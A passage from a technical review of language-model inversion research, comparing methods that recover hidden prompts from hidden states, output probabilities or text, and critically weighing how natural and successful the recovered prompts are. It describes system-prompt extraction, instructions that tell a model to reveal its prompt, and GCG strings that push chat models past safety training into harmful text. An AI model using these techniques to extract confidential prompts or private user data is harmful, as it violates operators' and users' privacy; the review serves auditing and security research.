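Among ordinary prompts, collisions seem to be absent or extremely rare. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about five billion pairs drawn from 100,000 prompts and found no two states within 10⁻⁶ of each other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, extended each with every token in the vocabulary, and again found no collision in more than 343 billion pairs per model. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also reports no collisions for Llama 3 and Qwen models, either at full precision or with hidden states rounded to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a modest number of collisions.

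Nikolaou and colleagues' recovery algorithm, SipIt, needs more than the last state. It uses the hidden states at every position of the prompt, all from one layer. The state at a position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the algorithm can work from left to right:

1. Run the model on single tokens until one gives the observed first state. Here that token is "Who".
2. Put candidate tokens after "Who" until one gives the observed second state, which identifies "wrote".
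3. Continue in the same way to the end of the prompt.

With V tokens in the vocabulary, recovering a prompt of T tokens takes at most T × V trials. For a ten-token GPT-2 prompt, that is about 500,000 trials, whereas a search without these states would have 10⁴⁷ possible prompts to consider. SipIt also uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. In a test on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens, 10 of them random, it recovered every prompt in an average of 28 seconds. Trying tokens in random order also recovered them all but took about 140 times as long. PEZ, the continuous search that computes its gradients at the nearest real tokens, recovered none. SipIt also tolerates noise in the observed states if the noise is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

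Few people have access to these hidden states. Nikolaou and colleagues mention that someone could get them from a leaked cache, or from a service that splits a model across several computers, where an operator in the middle receives the hidden states but not the text.

None of this makes output text invertible. Different prompts produce different last hidden states, and turning those states into probabilities loses little or no information. Choosing a token then discards nearly all of it, since greedy decoding keeps only which token was most probable. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* gives the example of "3-1" and "1+1", which both lead to "2". The hidden states for the two prompts still differ.

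The amount of information in a prompt determines the minimum amount of output an investigator needs to recover it. One token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, and an output token usually carries far less because it is often predictable. A random ten-token prompt contains about 156 bits, so responses shorter than ten tokens could not distinguish all such prompts, and in practice the responses would have to be much longer.

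SipIt can't recover the prompt from the last hidden state alone. That state almost certainly belongs to only one prompt, but knowing this doesn't provide a way to find the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for this case to future work.

### Output probabilities

In 2023, Morris and colleagues trained an inverter to recover prompts from a single next-token distribution. They fine-tuned T5, a pretrained text-to-text model, on about two million instructions. Nazir and Morris report that this inverter recovers 26.6% of held-out prompts exactly from the base version of Llama 2 7B, with a token F1 of 77.8%. It recovers 17% from the chat version, and a variant tuned for that version does better.

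It uses only one distribution because each one contains a number for every token in the vocabulary. A service may make each number expensive to obtain, and a long series of distributions would be hard for T5 to process. PILS, the 2025 successor, can use several distributions because most of the numbers are redundant.

The last layer computes the score of token i as wᵢ · h, where h is the hidden state with D entries and wᵢ is a fixed weight vector for the token. Subtracting the log-probability of one reference token from the others removes the normalising constant, which leaves

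log pᵢ − log p_ref = (wᵢ − w_ref) · h

Each difference gives a linear equation in the D entries of h. If D of these equations are independent, they determine h, which determines the probability of every other token.

Suppose a model has D = 2 and weight vectors (2, 0) for "The", (1, 1) for "A", (3, 1) for "Charles" and (0, 0) for the reference token. If the measured differences are 2 for "The" and 3 for "A", then 2h₁ = 2 and h₁ + h₂ = 3, so the state must be (1, 2). The difference for "Charles" is then 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5, so there is no need to measure it.

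Llama 2 7B has 32,000 tokens but only 4,096 entries in its hidden state, so about 4,100 log-probabilities contain the information in all 32,000. An investigator without the weights can't solve for the hidden state, but the log-probability differences are a fixed linear transformation of it, and the inverter learns to use them. In practice Nazir and Morris use 100 extra tokens, because some weight vectors are nearly redundant. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimate that PILS could cover 21 generation steps with fewer log-probabilities than the older method needs for one.

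The results below are for Llama 2 7B Chat, with exact match first and token F1 second, both in percent. The instructions are held-out examples from the same collection as the training data, while the code requests and conversations come from other sources. Output2prompt, a 2024 method from Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, uses only text.

| Method | Instructions | Code requests | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
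| Morris and colleagues (tuned variant) | 23.4 / 75.8 | 8.2 / 73.9 | 6.6 / 54.2 |
| Output2prompt | 21.1 / 79.5 | 16.9 / 80.3 | 1.2 / 42.7 |
| PILS, one step | 24.3 / 72.9 | 3.2 / 68.1 | 1.5 / 39.6 |
| PILS, 64 steps | 51.1 / 88.9 | 60.5 / 93.1 | 13.0 / 65.7 |

The gain "from 17% to 60%" in the abstract is for code requests, the best case. The 17% comes from a method that uses less evidence than PILS. The best earlier method using probabilities recovered 8.2% of those prompts, so the gain over that method is even larger. On conversations, PILS recovers only about one prompt in eight.

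PILS with one step is only about as good as the method of Morris and colleagues, so compression alone achieves little and the improvement comes from the later steps. The first distribution already reflects a hidden state that should identify the whole prompt, so the later steps apparently present the same information in a form that T5 can use more easily. Nazir and Morris attribute this to echoing, which means that a model tends to repeat or paraphrase its prompt as it answers. In one example, the inverter could identify "afraid" in the prompt only once the response had mentioned "fear". The 64-step result comes from an inverter trained on 32 steps, so longer responses help without further training.

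Echoing also explains why base models can be easier to invert, since chat training discourages word-for-word repetition. With the base version of Llama 2, the best of a pool of instructions telling the model to reveal its prompt beat PILS on code requests (61.5% against 48.1%) and on conversations (64.5% against 35.4%). The average instruction in the pool did far worse than the best one.

System prompts remain difficult to recover. On a public collection of role-playing instructions, PILS reached a token F1 of 38% and a BLEU score of 7.7. Fine-tuning on 50 examples raised the token F1 to 51%, but much of the wording was still wrong.

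### Searching for matching probabilities

An investigator who has the target model's weights can search for a prompt that reproduces the observed probabilities, without using an inverter. Skapars and colleagues do this with SODA (Sparse One-hot Discrete Adam). SODA minimises the distance between the probabilities the hidden prompt produced and those the candidate produces, rather than raising the likelihood of a text. If injectivity carries over to the probabilities, only the original prompt brings this distance to zero.

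Like GBDA, SODA keeps a score for every token at every position and gives the model a blend of embeddings. It adds no random noise. All scores start at zero, which makes each position an equal mixture of the whole vocabulary. Each step then does the following:

1. Compute the gradient of the distance with respect to the scores, and update them with Adam, a standard optimiser that keeps running averages of the gradient and its square.
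2. Multiply every score by 0.9, so that a token which stops receiving support loses half its score in about seven steps.
3. Take the highest-scoring token at each position and run the model on that real prompt. If the distance is zero up to rounding error, stop.

With the settings for the smallest model tested, SODA resets Adam's running averages to zero every 50 steps. Every 1,500 steps, it also replaces the scores with small random numbers. Adam normally corrects for its averages starting at zero, but SODA omits this correction. After a reset, the average of the squared gradient recovers more slowly than the average of the gradient, so steps are up to three times their usual size if the gradient stays steady. This may help the search leave a poor solution.

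These details matter more than the general approach. The tests used TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. SODA exactly recovered 79.5% of random prompts of one to ten tokens from the full probabilities of a single output token. That fell to 20% without the decay, 44% without the resets, and 46% with Adam's usual correction. The best previously published method in the comparison recovered 19.7%, GCG 11.8%, and ARCA 10.1%.

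On natural prompts of the same lengths, SODA recovered 95.7% of extracts from children's stories and 87.6% from Reddit comments. Adding a fluency term raised these figures by at most a few points. The claim that SODA can recover natural prompts of up to 17 tokens rests on selected examples, for which Skapars and colleagues ran the search from 100 starting points. One was a 12-token comment, "But I was hoping some people more knowledgeable than myself could help". The longest example from the stories had 17 tokens, and the longest from Reddit had 13. They report no success rate for natural prompts of this length, so the examples show that recovery is possible but not how often it succeeds.

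With the full probabilities, SODA returned no false positives (prompts that reproduce the probabilities without being the original), even when the search assumed the wrong prompt length. A perfect match can therefore be trusted under the conditions tested, which were limited to random prompts of at most five tokens. The injectivity theorem supports expecting no false positives on longer prompts, but this was not measured.

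For prompts of up to three tokens, Skapars and colleagues also varied how much of the output SODA could use. With one output token, SODA recovered 99.9% of prompts from all 50,257 scores, 91.8% from the top 100 and 19.5% from the top five. With the top five scores for each of 25 output tokens, it recovered 85.7%. A service that shows only a few probabilities per token can therefore still reveal short prompts if its responses are long enough.

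The results are very different when the search has only the output text to match. When it had one output token, 98.2% of the prompts it reported as solutions were wrong. That figure fell to 15% with 25 tokens and to zero with 50, but even with 50 tokens SODA found the true prompt only 16.5% of the time. For such short prompts, a long greedy response often seems to be enough to identify the prompt, but the text gives the search too little guidance to find it.

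### Text alone

Methods that use only text must rely more on knowledge of what prompts usually look like. Output2prompt fine-tunes T5 to generate the prompt from the responses. Suhail and colleagues report that it was trained on 30,000 prompts and usually uses about 64 responses per prompt.

Several responses to the same prompt help only if the model samples them. One may then mention the Beagle and another the book, and each new detail narrows down the prompt. With enough samples, the investigator could estimate the token probabilities from their frequencies and would then have the information that PILS uses. But estimating a probability of 1% to within a tenth of its value takes about 10,000 samples. For a system prompt, asking different questions is more useful than repeating one, because a question about refunds and a question about tone bring out different instructions.

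*An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* improves on output2prompt by using the target model as part of the inverter. Its method, Inv²A, trains a T5 encoder to turn the responses into vectors, which it feeds to the target model in place of token embeddings. The target model, whose weights stay fixed, then generates the prompt. The investigator therefore needs the target model's weights as well as the text of its responses.

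The encoder first learns to give similar vectors to different responses from the same prompt, and different vectors to responses from different prompts. It then learns from pairs of responses and prompts to produce vectors from which the target model writes the original prompt. With several responses, Inv²A encodes each one separately and joins the results. For eight responses of equal length, this takes about an eighth as many attention calculations as reading them as one text.

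The main test used eight collections of instructions, with 15,000 training prompts and 500 test prompts from each. Inv²A received one response of up to 256 tokens, sampled from Llama 2 7B Chat at a high temperature. It recovered 10.4% of the prompts exactly, compared with 4.0% for output2prompt and 4.3% for GPT-4o with four worked examples. Token F1 was 65.9% for Inv²A and 60.2% for output2prompt. In the PILS comparison, output2prompt recovered 21.1% of instructions exactly, so an exact-match rate is hard to interpret without knowing the test conditions.

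Inv²A guessed each system prompt from eight responses, each to a different question. GPT-4o, acting as a judge of similarity, scored the guesses at 94.2%, and cosine similarity was 92.8%, but only two of the 500 guesses (0.4%) matched exactly. The guesses may be good enough for a competitor who wants to imitate a product, but they would almost never give someone the exact wording. The test prompts were synthetic, written by GPT-3.5 from descriptions of real applications.

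PTP (previous-token prediction), from July 2026, doesn't need the target model's weights or a large collection of prompts. Suhail and colleagues have the target model write up to 256 tokens starting from each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary, which takes about an hour on one GPU. They reverse these texts and train a reverse language model on them from scratch, with fresh texts in every pass. They then train the reverse model on 400 real user prompts paired with the target's responses. At test time, the reverse model reads one response and writes the prompt backwards.

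On 100 held-out prompts to Qwen3-0.6B, each about 25 to 30 tokens long, PTP reached a BLEU score of 63.1 and a token F1 of 63.6%, compared with 40.6 and 21.0% for the best version of output2prompt. Output2prompt was slightly ahead on cosine similarity, 89.4% to 86.1%, so it captured the subject at least as well but got fewer of the tokens right.

The paper also reports an "exact" score of 64.8% for PTP, which can't be an ordinary exact-match rate. Every exactly recovered prompt has a token F1 of 100%, so the average token F1 can't be lower than the exact-match rate. For both PTP and output2prompt, it is lower than the reported "exact" score. That score may be the share of tokens in the right position, although the appendix defines it as a match of the whole prompt. Either way, PTP's score isn't comparable with the 51% for PILS.

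"Near-exact" in the title refers to getting most individual tokens right. The paper's formal definition is looser and accepts any prompt that produces a similar enough response. Suhail and colleagues see this as an advantage, since sampling from the reverse model gives a range of prompts with similar effects. In one example, they drew seven prompts for a response about competitors' prices, and the third was the original. Someone who didn't know the original would have had no obvious reason to choose the third prompt.

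### Why long and random prompts are harder

Exact match penalises length severely because a single wrong token spoils the result. If a method gets each token right 95% of the time, independently, it recovers 60% of ten-token prompts and 0.6% of hundred-token prompts. The evidence also has to cover more tokens. SODA's success on random prompts, in percent, falls steeply with length:

| Target model | 2 tokens | 4 tokens | 6 tokens | 8 tokens | 10 tokens |
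|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 100.0 | 99.4 | 95.9 | 66.0 | 13.6 |
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 100.0 | 98.9 | 71.4 | 10.6 | 0.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 (3 billion parameters) | 99.6 | 74.1 | 14.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Skapars and colleagues found that larger models were not necessarily harder to invert. The 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 was about as easy to invert as the 85-million-parameter version, and easier than a Qwen model with a third as many parameters but three times the vocabulary. All these searches stopped at 100,000 steps, and more steps would probably have recovered some of the longer prompts. Tokens in the middle of a prompt were the hardest to recover. The last token has the most direct influence on the output, but Skapars and colleagues have no explanation for why the first token is also relatively easy to recover.

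Random prompts are harder to recover because their tokens don't help predict one another. A random token from GPT-2's vocabulary carries 15.6 bits of information. A token of ordinary English carries about 4.2 bits at a perplexity of 18, which is roughly what a mid-sized model achieves. Recovering ten tokens of English therefore means finding about 42 bits instead of 156. A trained inverter relies heavily on prompts being predictable. When Skapars and colleagues trained one on children's stories and gave it 25 tokens of text output, it recovered 29.4% of new story prompts, 9.9% of Reddit prompts and 0.2% of random ones.

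SODA recovered natural prompts more easily even without a fluency term, so predictability can't be the whole explanation. Skapars and colleagues suspect that a model's output retains more information about a prompt when the prompt resembles the model's training text.

The same difficulty gives passwords and account numbers some protection. On synthetic chatbot messages of 15 to 24 tokens, SODA recovered none exactly. It placed 2.9% of the ordinary tokens correctly, but only 0.7% of those in names, passwords, card numbers and other personal details. It still placed 139 private tokens correctly, nine of them from passwords.

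## How often the prompts found are natural

Papers on inversion usually report how often their prompts produce the target output, and some also report how readable the prompts are. They almost never report how often a prompt is both readable and successful, so there is no good overall figure for how often inversion finds a natural prompt. The evidence suggests that gradient searches starting from random tokens hardly ever return one, even when they succeed on most of their targets. Searches that start from a plausible question return more readable prompts, but in the few published examples many of these prompts don't produce the target output.

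### Measuring naturalness

The easiest measure to compute is the prompt's perplexity under a language model. This model should not be one used in the search, because a search with a fluency term lowers perplexity under one particular model and may do so by exploiting that model's mistakes instead of finding better English. Jones and colleagues had a similar problem when their objective included a neural toxicity classifier. The search returned texts that the classifier misclassified and that did not show the behaviour they wanted, so they summed a toxicity score for each token instead. They graded the naturalness of their prompts with GPT-3, which was not used in the search.

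Even with a separate grading model, low perplexity doesn't make a prompt natural, since copying prompts can be fluent. Length also matters, because the first word of any text is hard to predict, and in a two-token prompt it makes up half of the average. A sensible fragment such as "Florida governor" can therefore score worse than a long, meaningless sentence. Perplexities are comparable only between prompts of similar length graded by the same model.

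Human raters can judge prompts by criteria closer to what an auditor wants. Cardoso and colleagues, who search for prompts that activate a feature inside a model, had three raters, one of them an author of the paper, assess prompts for 60 features. For each feature, the raters saw an explanation, some ordinary texts that activate it strongly, and three prompts in random order, one from each search condition. The highest rating meant that the pattern was obvious in the prompt and matched the examples. ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher than the others. But this scale measures whether a prompt is informative, so gibberish containing one telling word might also score well.

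A language model can judge thousands of prompts cheaply, but the result depends heavily on the question. If the judge has to pick the most natural of four prompts, it will pick one even if all four are unnatural. Asking whether a person might have written a given prompt avoids this, but the judge may be too strict or too lenient. The simplest check is to mix in prompts that people wrote, without telling the judge which ones they are. If the judge accepts only 85% of those and 80% of a method's prompts, the method is close to human level.

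### Counting over all targets

The most useful figure is the joint rate, the share of attempted targets for which a method returns a prompt that is natural and also works. It can't be worked out from separate figures for success and naturalness. If half of a method's prompts work and half are natural, the joint rate could be anything from zero to 50%. It may well be near the bottom of that range, because searches often make the target output more likely by making the prompt less fluent.

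The rate of natural prompts depends on the denominator as much as on the number of natural prompts. In an invented example, two methods each attempt the same 200 targets, and at least one method finds a working prompt for 90 of them.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Targets with a working prompt | 80 | 20 |
| Targets with a natural working prompt | 20 | 12 |
| Natural share of all 200 targets | 10% | 6% |
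| Natural share of the 90 targets that either method reached | 22% | 13% |
| Natural share of the method's own successes | 25% | 60% |

Method A finds more natural prompts than method B, but leaving out each method's failed searches makes B look more than twice as good. B's successful searches gave natural prompts 60% of the time, but this might be because B fails on every target that is at all difficult. Dividing each method's number of natural prompts by the 90 targets that either method reached, as in Jones and colleagues' normalised success rate, gives figures more than twice as high as dividing by all targets.

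The rate also depends on how repeated runs are counted. If a single run has a 10% chance of finding a natural working prompt, and the runs are independent, five runs have a 41% chance of finding at least one. Counting a target as solved when any of five runs succeeds therefore gives a much higher rate than averaging over runs.

### BayesPrompt's evaluation

Nando Tezoh and colleagues compared naturalness most directly. For each of their 371 question-answer pairs, they used four methods to search for a prompt that would lead their 1-billion-parameter target model to the answer: BayesPrompt's sampler, GCG, GCG with the prior added to its objective, and PEZ. They then had a language model pick the most plausible question for the answer from the four results.

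The judge picked the sampler's question in 329 cases, or 89%. PEZ won 23 times, GCG 13 times and GCG with the prior 6 times. In a separate grammar test, on a scale from 0 to 1, most of the sampler's questions scored between 0.9 and 1.0. The other methods' scores varied widely, with peaks between 0.4 and 0.5.

The large margin shows that the sampler's questions look much more like English, but it doesn't show how many of them are natural, because the judge only compared the four results with each other. For one target, the sampler's question was the unnatural "what of what world was set in what show?", but its rivals included "Kontersonadio Jaydetecti". Neither test included the original questions as candidates. This matters especially for the grammar scores, because real questions in this dataset can be untidy, such as "when were tomatoes brought to spain how did they end up in italy". It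 would be useful to know how the judge scores that question.

The instructions to the judge raise further doubts. Nando Tezoh and colleagues asked it to rank the questions by how likely each was to "naturally elicit the target answer from a knowledgeable assistant". They told it to give the most weight to relevance to the answer, and to consider naturalness, non-English characters and any words shared with the answer. The judge therefore estimated what some knowledgeable assistant would say, whereas inversion is meant to find out what this particular model says. The instructions also named the four methods, so the judge may have known which method produced each question.

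The comparison was also uneven because the sampler had its warm start, while the other three methods started from random tokens. The ablation described below shows that the starting point has a very large effect on fluency.

### Do BayesPrompt's questions produce the answer?

The paper reports no success rate. It lists example prompts for 13 targets in a table, but the entries in the table's "Target-Answers" column often differ from the intended answer. For the target "Roger Federer", for example, the entry beside GCG's prompt is "Lengulk".

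No caption explains the column, but the entries beside the found prompts are almost certainly the model's own replies. GCG's prompt in that example begins with "lengULK", and the reply seems to take a word from it. PEZ's prompt for the year in which Texas joined the United States ends in "In179", and the entry beside it repeats the whole prompt with one more digit, so it ends in "In1792". That can't be a target from a dataset of factual questions, but it is the sort of thing a small model writes when given a meaningless prompt.

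On this reading, the sampler's prompts produced the target in 2 of the 13 examples. The prompt "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page" led to Roger Federer, and "who the most professional racing driver is in the current century" to Sebastian Vettel. Both are readable, if slightly odd. Most of the other eleven are readable but are about something else. For the date when Texas became part of the United States, the sampler produced "when did the t book first be around", and the model's output was "around 1960".

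GCG also produced the target in 2 of the 13 examples, but its prompts were unreadable. PEZ and GCG with the prior never produced a full match, though each came close once.

If these examples were typical, the sampler's joint rate would be at most about 15%. But the paper doesn't explain how they were chosen, and 13 examples are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if they were chosen at random, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 45%.

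The paper's main measure of success is the likelihood of the answer, on which the sampler scores only slightly below the original questions. The original questions may be a weak baseline, because a model with a billion parameters can't correctly answer many factual questions and so gives the right answer a low probability even when asked the original question. The table doesn't show whether the model answered the original questions correctly, because their rows contain the dataset's answers instead of the model's replies. GCG raised the likelihood well above that of the original questions, but most of its example prompts still failed to produce the answer. Running greedy decoding on all 371 prompts and the 371 original questions would have shown how often each set produces the answer.

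### Is the objective or the search to blame?

Nando Tezoh and colleagues blame unreadable prompts on an objective that leaves out the prior. Their own ablation supports this only in part. They ran GCG with and without the prior, from random tokens and from the reverse model's questions, and compared the results with the original questions:

| | Random start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| GCG without the prior | Likelihood far above the original's; unreadable | Likelihood still far above; more fluent, but far from the original |
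| GCG with the prior | Likelihood close to the original's; unreadable | Likelihood somewhat lower; fluency overlaps substantially with the original's |

When GCG has the prior but starts from random tokens, its prompts are unnatural because the search fails to find better ones. They have about the same likelihood as the original questions but a far lower prior, so they score far lower on the product of the two, the quantity the search maximizes. These searches used a fixed length of ten tokens, so they couldn't have found an original question of another length, but most short answers should have some sensible ten-token question.

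When GCG has a warm start but no prior, the search begins at a readable question but moves away from it, because swapping in odd tokens raises the likelihood of the target output and the objective doesn't penalize them. With the prior added, the objective also favors readable prompts, so the search is more likely to stay among them after the warm start.

Nando Tezoh and colleagues describe GCG with both improvements as broadly comparable to BayesPrompt's sampler, with the sampler slightly ahead on both likelihood and fluency. The sampler's 329 wins are therefore probably due more to the warm start than to the sampling. Repeating the judge's comparison with warm starts for all four methods would show how much of the sampler's advantage remains.

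They also don't report results for the reverse model's questions before any search, so it is hard to tell how much the later steps contribute. In one example, the search seems to have made the prompt more successful but added little to its fluency. Starting from the reverse model's question, PEZ returned "who the most professional racing driver is in the world?", which is readable enough that the search may hardly have changed it. The model replied "Denny Hulme". The sampler's version, which ends in "the current century", produced the correct answer, Sebastian Vettel.

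In the four warm-start examples, GCG without the prior produced the target every time, but with prompts like "whoafka most professionalül driver Nicoilloworth" followed by two Chinese characters. With the prior, its prompts were much more readable but produced the target only twice.

All these fluency figures come from the same forward model that supplies the prior, so they measure how well each method met its own objective. The differences might be smaller if a separate model scored the prompts.

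### ARCA's prompts

Jones and colleagues describe the prompts that ARCA finds when it reverses a model as "often unnatural or gibberish". They discuss only a selection of the prompts from the experiments with a fluency term or a fixed opening, so the proportion of natural ones among them is weak evidence of how often those experiments produce natural prompts.

They also measured naturalness without any such help. Using two-token toxic comments as targets, they took 100 successful prompts of each length from two to eight tokens and computed their average log-perplexity under GPT-3. At every length, the prompts for GPT-J were more fluent than those for GPT-2. The difference in log-perplexity averaged 1.8, ranged from 0.6 to 5.0, and was greatest for short prompts. If these are natural logarithms, a difference of 1.8 means that the GPT-J prompts had about a sixth of the perplexity of the GPT-2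 prompts.

Jones and colleagues conclude that prompts become more natural as the target model improves. This is encouraging, since ARCA's objective did not reward fluency. But the comparison covers only two models, which differ in more than size, and includes only successful searches. If ARCA succeeded on an easier set of targets with GPT-J than with GPT-2, that alone could make GPT-J's prompts more fluent.

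Even the more natural prompts are far from natural. The randomly chosen three-token examples for GPT-J include "try installing little", "it utterly computer" and "to little downright". One of the ten, "assassins set to", might come from a headline, but few of the others could open an English sentence. The examples for GPT-2, such as "taboola sexist overtly", are worse, and are mostly strings of words that suit an insulting reply.

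Natural prompts turn up when the target is short and has strong associations. Among the results for US senators, GPT-2 continued "Florida governor" with "Rick Scott" and "Obama challenger" with "Mitt Romney". In the experiment with toxic comments, it continued "winners and" with "losers". People write all three phrases, and none of them dictates the output. An auditor can also learn from them, for example that GPT-2 linked Scott to an office he no longer held at the time.

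### Unreadable prompts for whole sentences

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, tested GCG on longer and more varied targets. They took 200 texts from each of four sources: opening sentences of Wikipedia articles, news headlines, opening sentences of work emails, and harmful strings such as threats. Each prompt had 20 tokens, started as a row of exclamation marks, and went through 1,000 steps of GCG. The target models were the chat versions of Llama 2 and two sizes of Vicuna, a chat model whose developers fine-tuned it on conversations that users had shared. A prompt counted as successful if the reply under greedy decoding contained the target word for word. The success rates, in percent, were:

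| Target model | Wikipedia | News headlines | Work emails | Harmful strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 66 | 40 | 35 | 81 |
| Vicuna 13B | 71 | 44 | 35 | 77 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40 | 29 | 20 | 55 |
| Llama 2 13B | 30 | 13 | 13 | 42 |

These rates include all the targets, so they are easier to interpret than ARCA's normalised figures. Harmful strings were the easiest targets for every model, although both model families had been trained to avoid such output. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that this training doesn't carry over to prompts so unlike ordinary text.

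Another factor is how predictable the target is. The harmful strings and Wikipedia sentences had lower average perplexity than the headlines and emails, though there was no clear trend among individual targets. For strings of random tokens, the success rate was below 3%. The rate also fell as targets got longer. For targets of up to ten tokens, it was 91% on Vicuna 7B and 71% on Llama 2 7B, but for targets of more than 22 tokens, it was below 20% on Vicuna and below 10% on Llama 2. Using prompts of 30 tokens instead of 20 raised the rate for Wikipedia sentences on Llama 2 7B from 40% to 67%. AutoPrompt reached only 15% on the same sentences with 20-token prompts.

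When Cherepanova and Zou also accepted replies whose embeddings were very similar to the target's, the success rates rose by only 1 to 14 percentage points. Most replies either matched the target exactly or were quite different from it.

Hardly any of these prompts can have been natural. Their average log-perplexity under Llama 2 7B was 11.7, compared with 11.6 for random tokens and 4.1 for natural prompts. (The paper calls these figures perplexity, but random tokens would score far higher if they weren't logarithms.) The spread around the average was only 0.6, so even an unusually fluent prompt from the search would have been far from the natural ones. A typical prompt, which made Vicuna 7B write "What is a neutrino? New app will help you discover mysterious particles", begins "fu nic particle? Nueerve rewrite". So although GCG's success rate was as high as 81%, the rate at which it found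 prompts that were both successful and natural was about zero.

Cherepanova and Zou also compared the unreadable prompts with readable ones that said "Repeat this sentence:" followed by the target. On the Llama 2 models, the unreadable prompts gave the target a higher likelihood for all four kinds of text. For harmful strings on the 7B model, the typical probability per token was about 62% after the unreadable prompt and 8% after the readable one. On the Vicuna models, the readable prompts gave the target a higher likelihood in seven of the eight comparisons.

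This comparison doesn't show that gibberish is a more reliable way to get a sentence out of Llama 2 than asking for it. A chat model may begin with something like "Sure, here is the sentence:" and then repeat the text perfectly. That reply would pass the paper's success test, which only requires the target to appear somewhere, but it would do badly on likelihood, which assumes that the target comes first. If a model gives the first word of a 15-token target a probability of 0.1% because it usually starts with "Sure", this adds 0.46 to the average negative log-probability per token, even if every later token is certain. The comparison may also favour the unreadable prompts, because the paper's text describes it as including only the successful ones. The paper doesn't give a success rate for the requests to repeat, which would have been more informative.

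A request to repeat the target is a copying prompt, and the paper's term "natural" describes only its wording. The experiment shows that a readable prompt is easy to write for almost any target if the prompt may contain the target, but not how many of the 800 targets have a natural prompt that omits it. "What is a neutrino?" would surely make the model write about neutrinos, but it probably wouldn't produce that headline.

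### Later evidence

Newer studies haven't closed the gap, although two of their results give something like a joint rate. All 50 of the DLMI prompts that Denamganaï and Subr list are unreadable, so their joint rate is zero. Consistent with this, *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) finds that optimised prompts consist mostly of punctuation and rare nouns.

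The other result comes from research on exact recovery. If a person wrote the original prompt, recovering it exactly means finding a natural prompt, unless the original dictated the output. The exact-match rates on such prompts are therefore rough lower bounds on the joint rate. They ranged from about 10% for Inv²A on instructions to 88% for SODA on short Reddit extracts. SODA is also a gradient search, but its rate is far higher than any achieved by the searches for a target text. It had far more evidence to work with than a short target text provides, and there was always a natural prompt to find. An auditor who writes down a worrying sentence can't be sure that any natural prompt would produce it.

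Models trained to write prompts, including reverse models like Pfau and colleagues', avoid most of the gibberish, but they may write copying prompts instead, as some of Li and colleagues' models did.

*PromptEvolver* (2026) searches for text prompts that make an image generator reproduce a given picture. Its evolutionary search edits whole prompts in ordinary language, so it never has to turn vectors or isolated tokens into sentences. It uses Mistral-7B, a language model from a different family than the one that writes the prompts, to score the prompts for 500 pictures. The average negative log-probability per token was between 2.8 and 2.9 for the evolved prompts, 6.9 for PEZ, and 7.1 for STEPS, another gradient method. Two methods that use no gradients scored 4.1 and 4.5. The evolved prompts were only 0.14 worse than those from the baseline vision-language model, so the search reduced their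 fluency only slightly. This supports the lesson of BayesPrompt's ablation that a search is much more likely to end with readable text if it starts with readable text and keeps it readable throughout. But a picture allows many acceptable descriptions, and a prompt can partly succeed, whereas a target text usually has to match word for word.

### The figures side by side

| Study | Method | Denominator | Success | Naturalness |
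|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nando Tezoh and colleagues | BayesPrompt's sampler, warm start | 371 answers for naturalness, 13 examples for success | 2 of 13 | Most plausible of four in 329 cases; grammar mostly 0.9 to 1.0 |
| Nando Tezoh and colleagues | GCG, random start | As above | 2 of 13 | Most plausible in 13 cases; grammar peaks at 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Nando Tezoh and colleagues | GCG with the prior, random start | As above | 0 of 13 | Most plausible in 6 cases; grammar peaks slightly higher than for GCG |
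| Jones and colleagues | ARCA on GPT-2 | 592 three-token comments, five runs each | Under 50%; 58% without the targets that no run reached | "Often unnatural or gibberish"; no count |
| Cherepanova and Zou | GCG, 20-token prompts | 800 texts per model | 25% to 57%, depending on the model | About as improbable as random tokens |
| Denamganaï and Subr | DLMI | 25 targets on each of two models | 24 and 2 | Perplexity above 140,000 for all 50 prompts |
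| Cardoso and colleagues | ADAPT | 60 features | No target text | More interpretable than its rivals, according to three raters |
| *PromptEvolver* | Evolutionary search | 500 pictures | No target text | Log-perplexity of 2.8 to 2.9, against 6.9 for PEZ |

The last two rows can't be compared with the others, because those searches weren't meant to produce a text. The first three rows share the same answers and the same judge, but the sampler had a better starting point than the other methods. The success rates of ARCA, GCG and DLMI come from different target models and from targets of very different lengths. Jones and colleagues also banned tokens that appear in the target, but Cherepanova and Zou did not. The perplexity figures come from different grading models, so a lower figure in one row doesn't mean that its prompts are more readable.

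## Why unreadable prompts work

Suppose a gradient search returns a string of word fragments that makes a model write a threat. Whether an auditor can learn anything from the string depends on why it works, and there are three main explanations. The string may have a meaning that the model can use but people can't see. It may exploit accidents of one model's training, and so reveal little about what other prompts would do. Or it may be mostly filler around a few related words, which the auditor could pick out and turn into a readable prompt.

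### Evil twins

An ordinary search looks for a prompt that produces one chosen text. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for strings that imitate a natural prompt across all the outputs it might lead to. They call such a string an evil twin. If p* is the natural prompt and p is the string, they measure the difference between the two by the KL divergence

d(p*‖p) = E[log P(a|p*) − log P(a|p)]

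where the average is over outputs a that the model samples after p*.

Nobody can average over every possible output, so the researchers sample n outputs after the natural prompt and compute

(1/n) × Σᵢ [log P(aᵢ|p*) − log P(aᵢ|p)]

The first term in each difference doesn't depend on p, so minimising the estimate is the same as maximising the sum of log P(aᵢ|p), which requires the sampled outputs but not the original prompt. In effect, this is inversion with many target outputs at once.

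The test used 100 instructions, with 100 replies to each sampled from Vicuna 7B. As a baseline, GPT-4 read the replies and guessed the instruction. GCG's prompt had a lower divergence than GPT-4's guess 92% of the time when the search started from that guess, but only 54% of the time when it started from arbitrary tokens.

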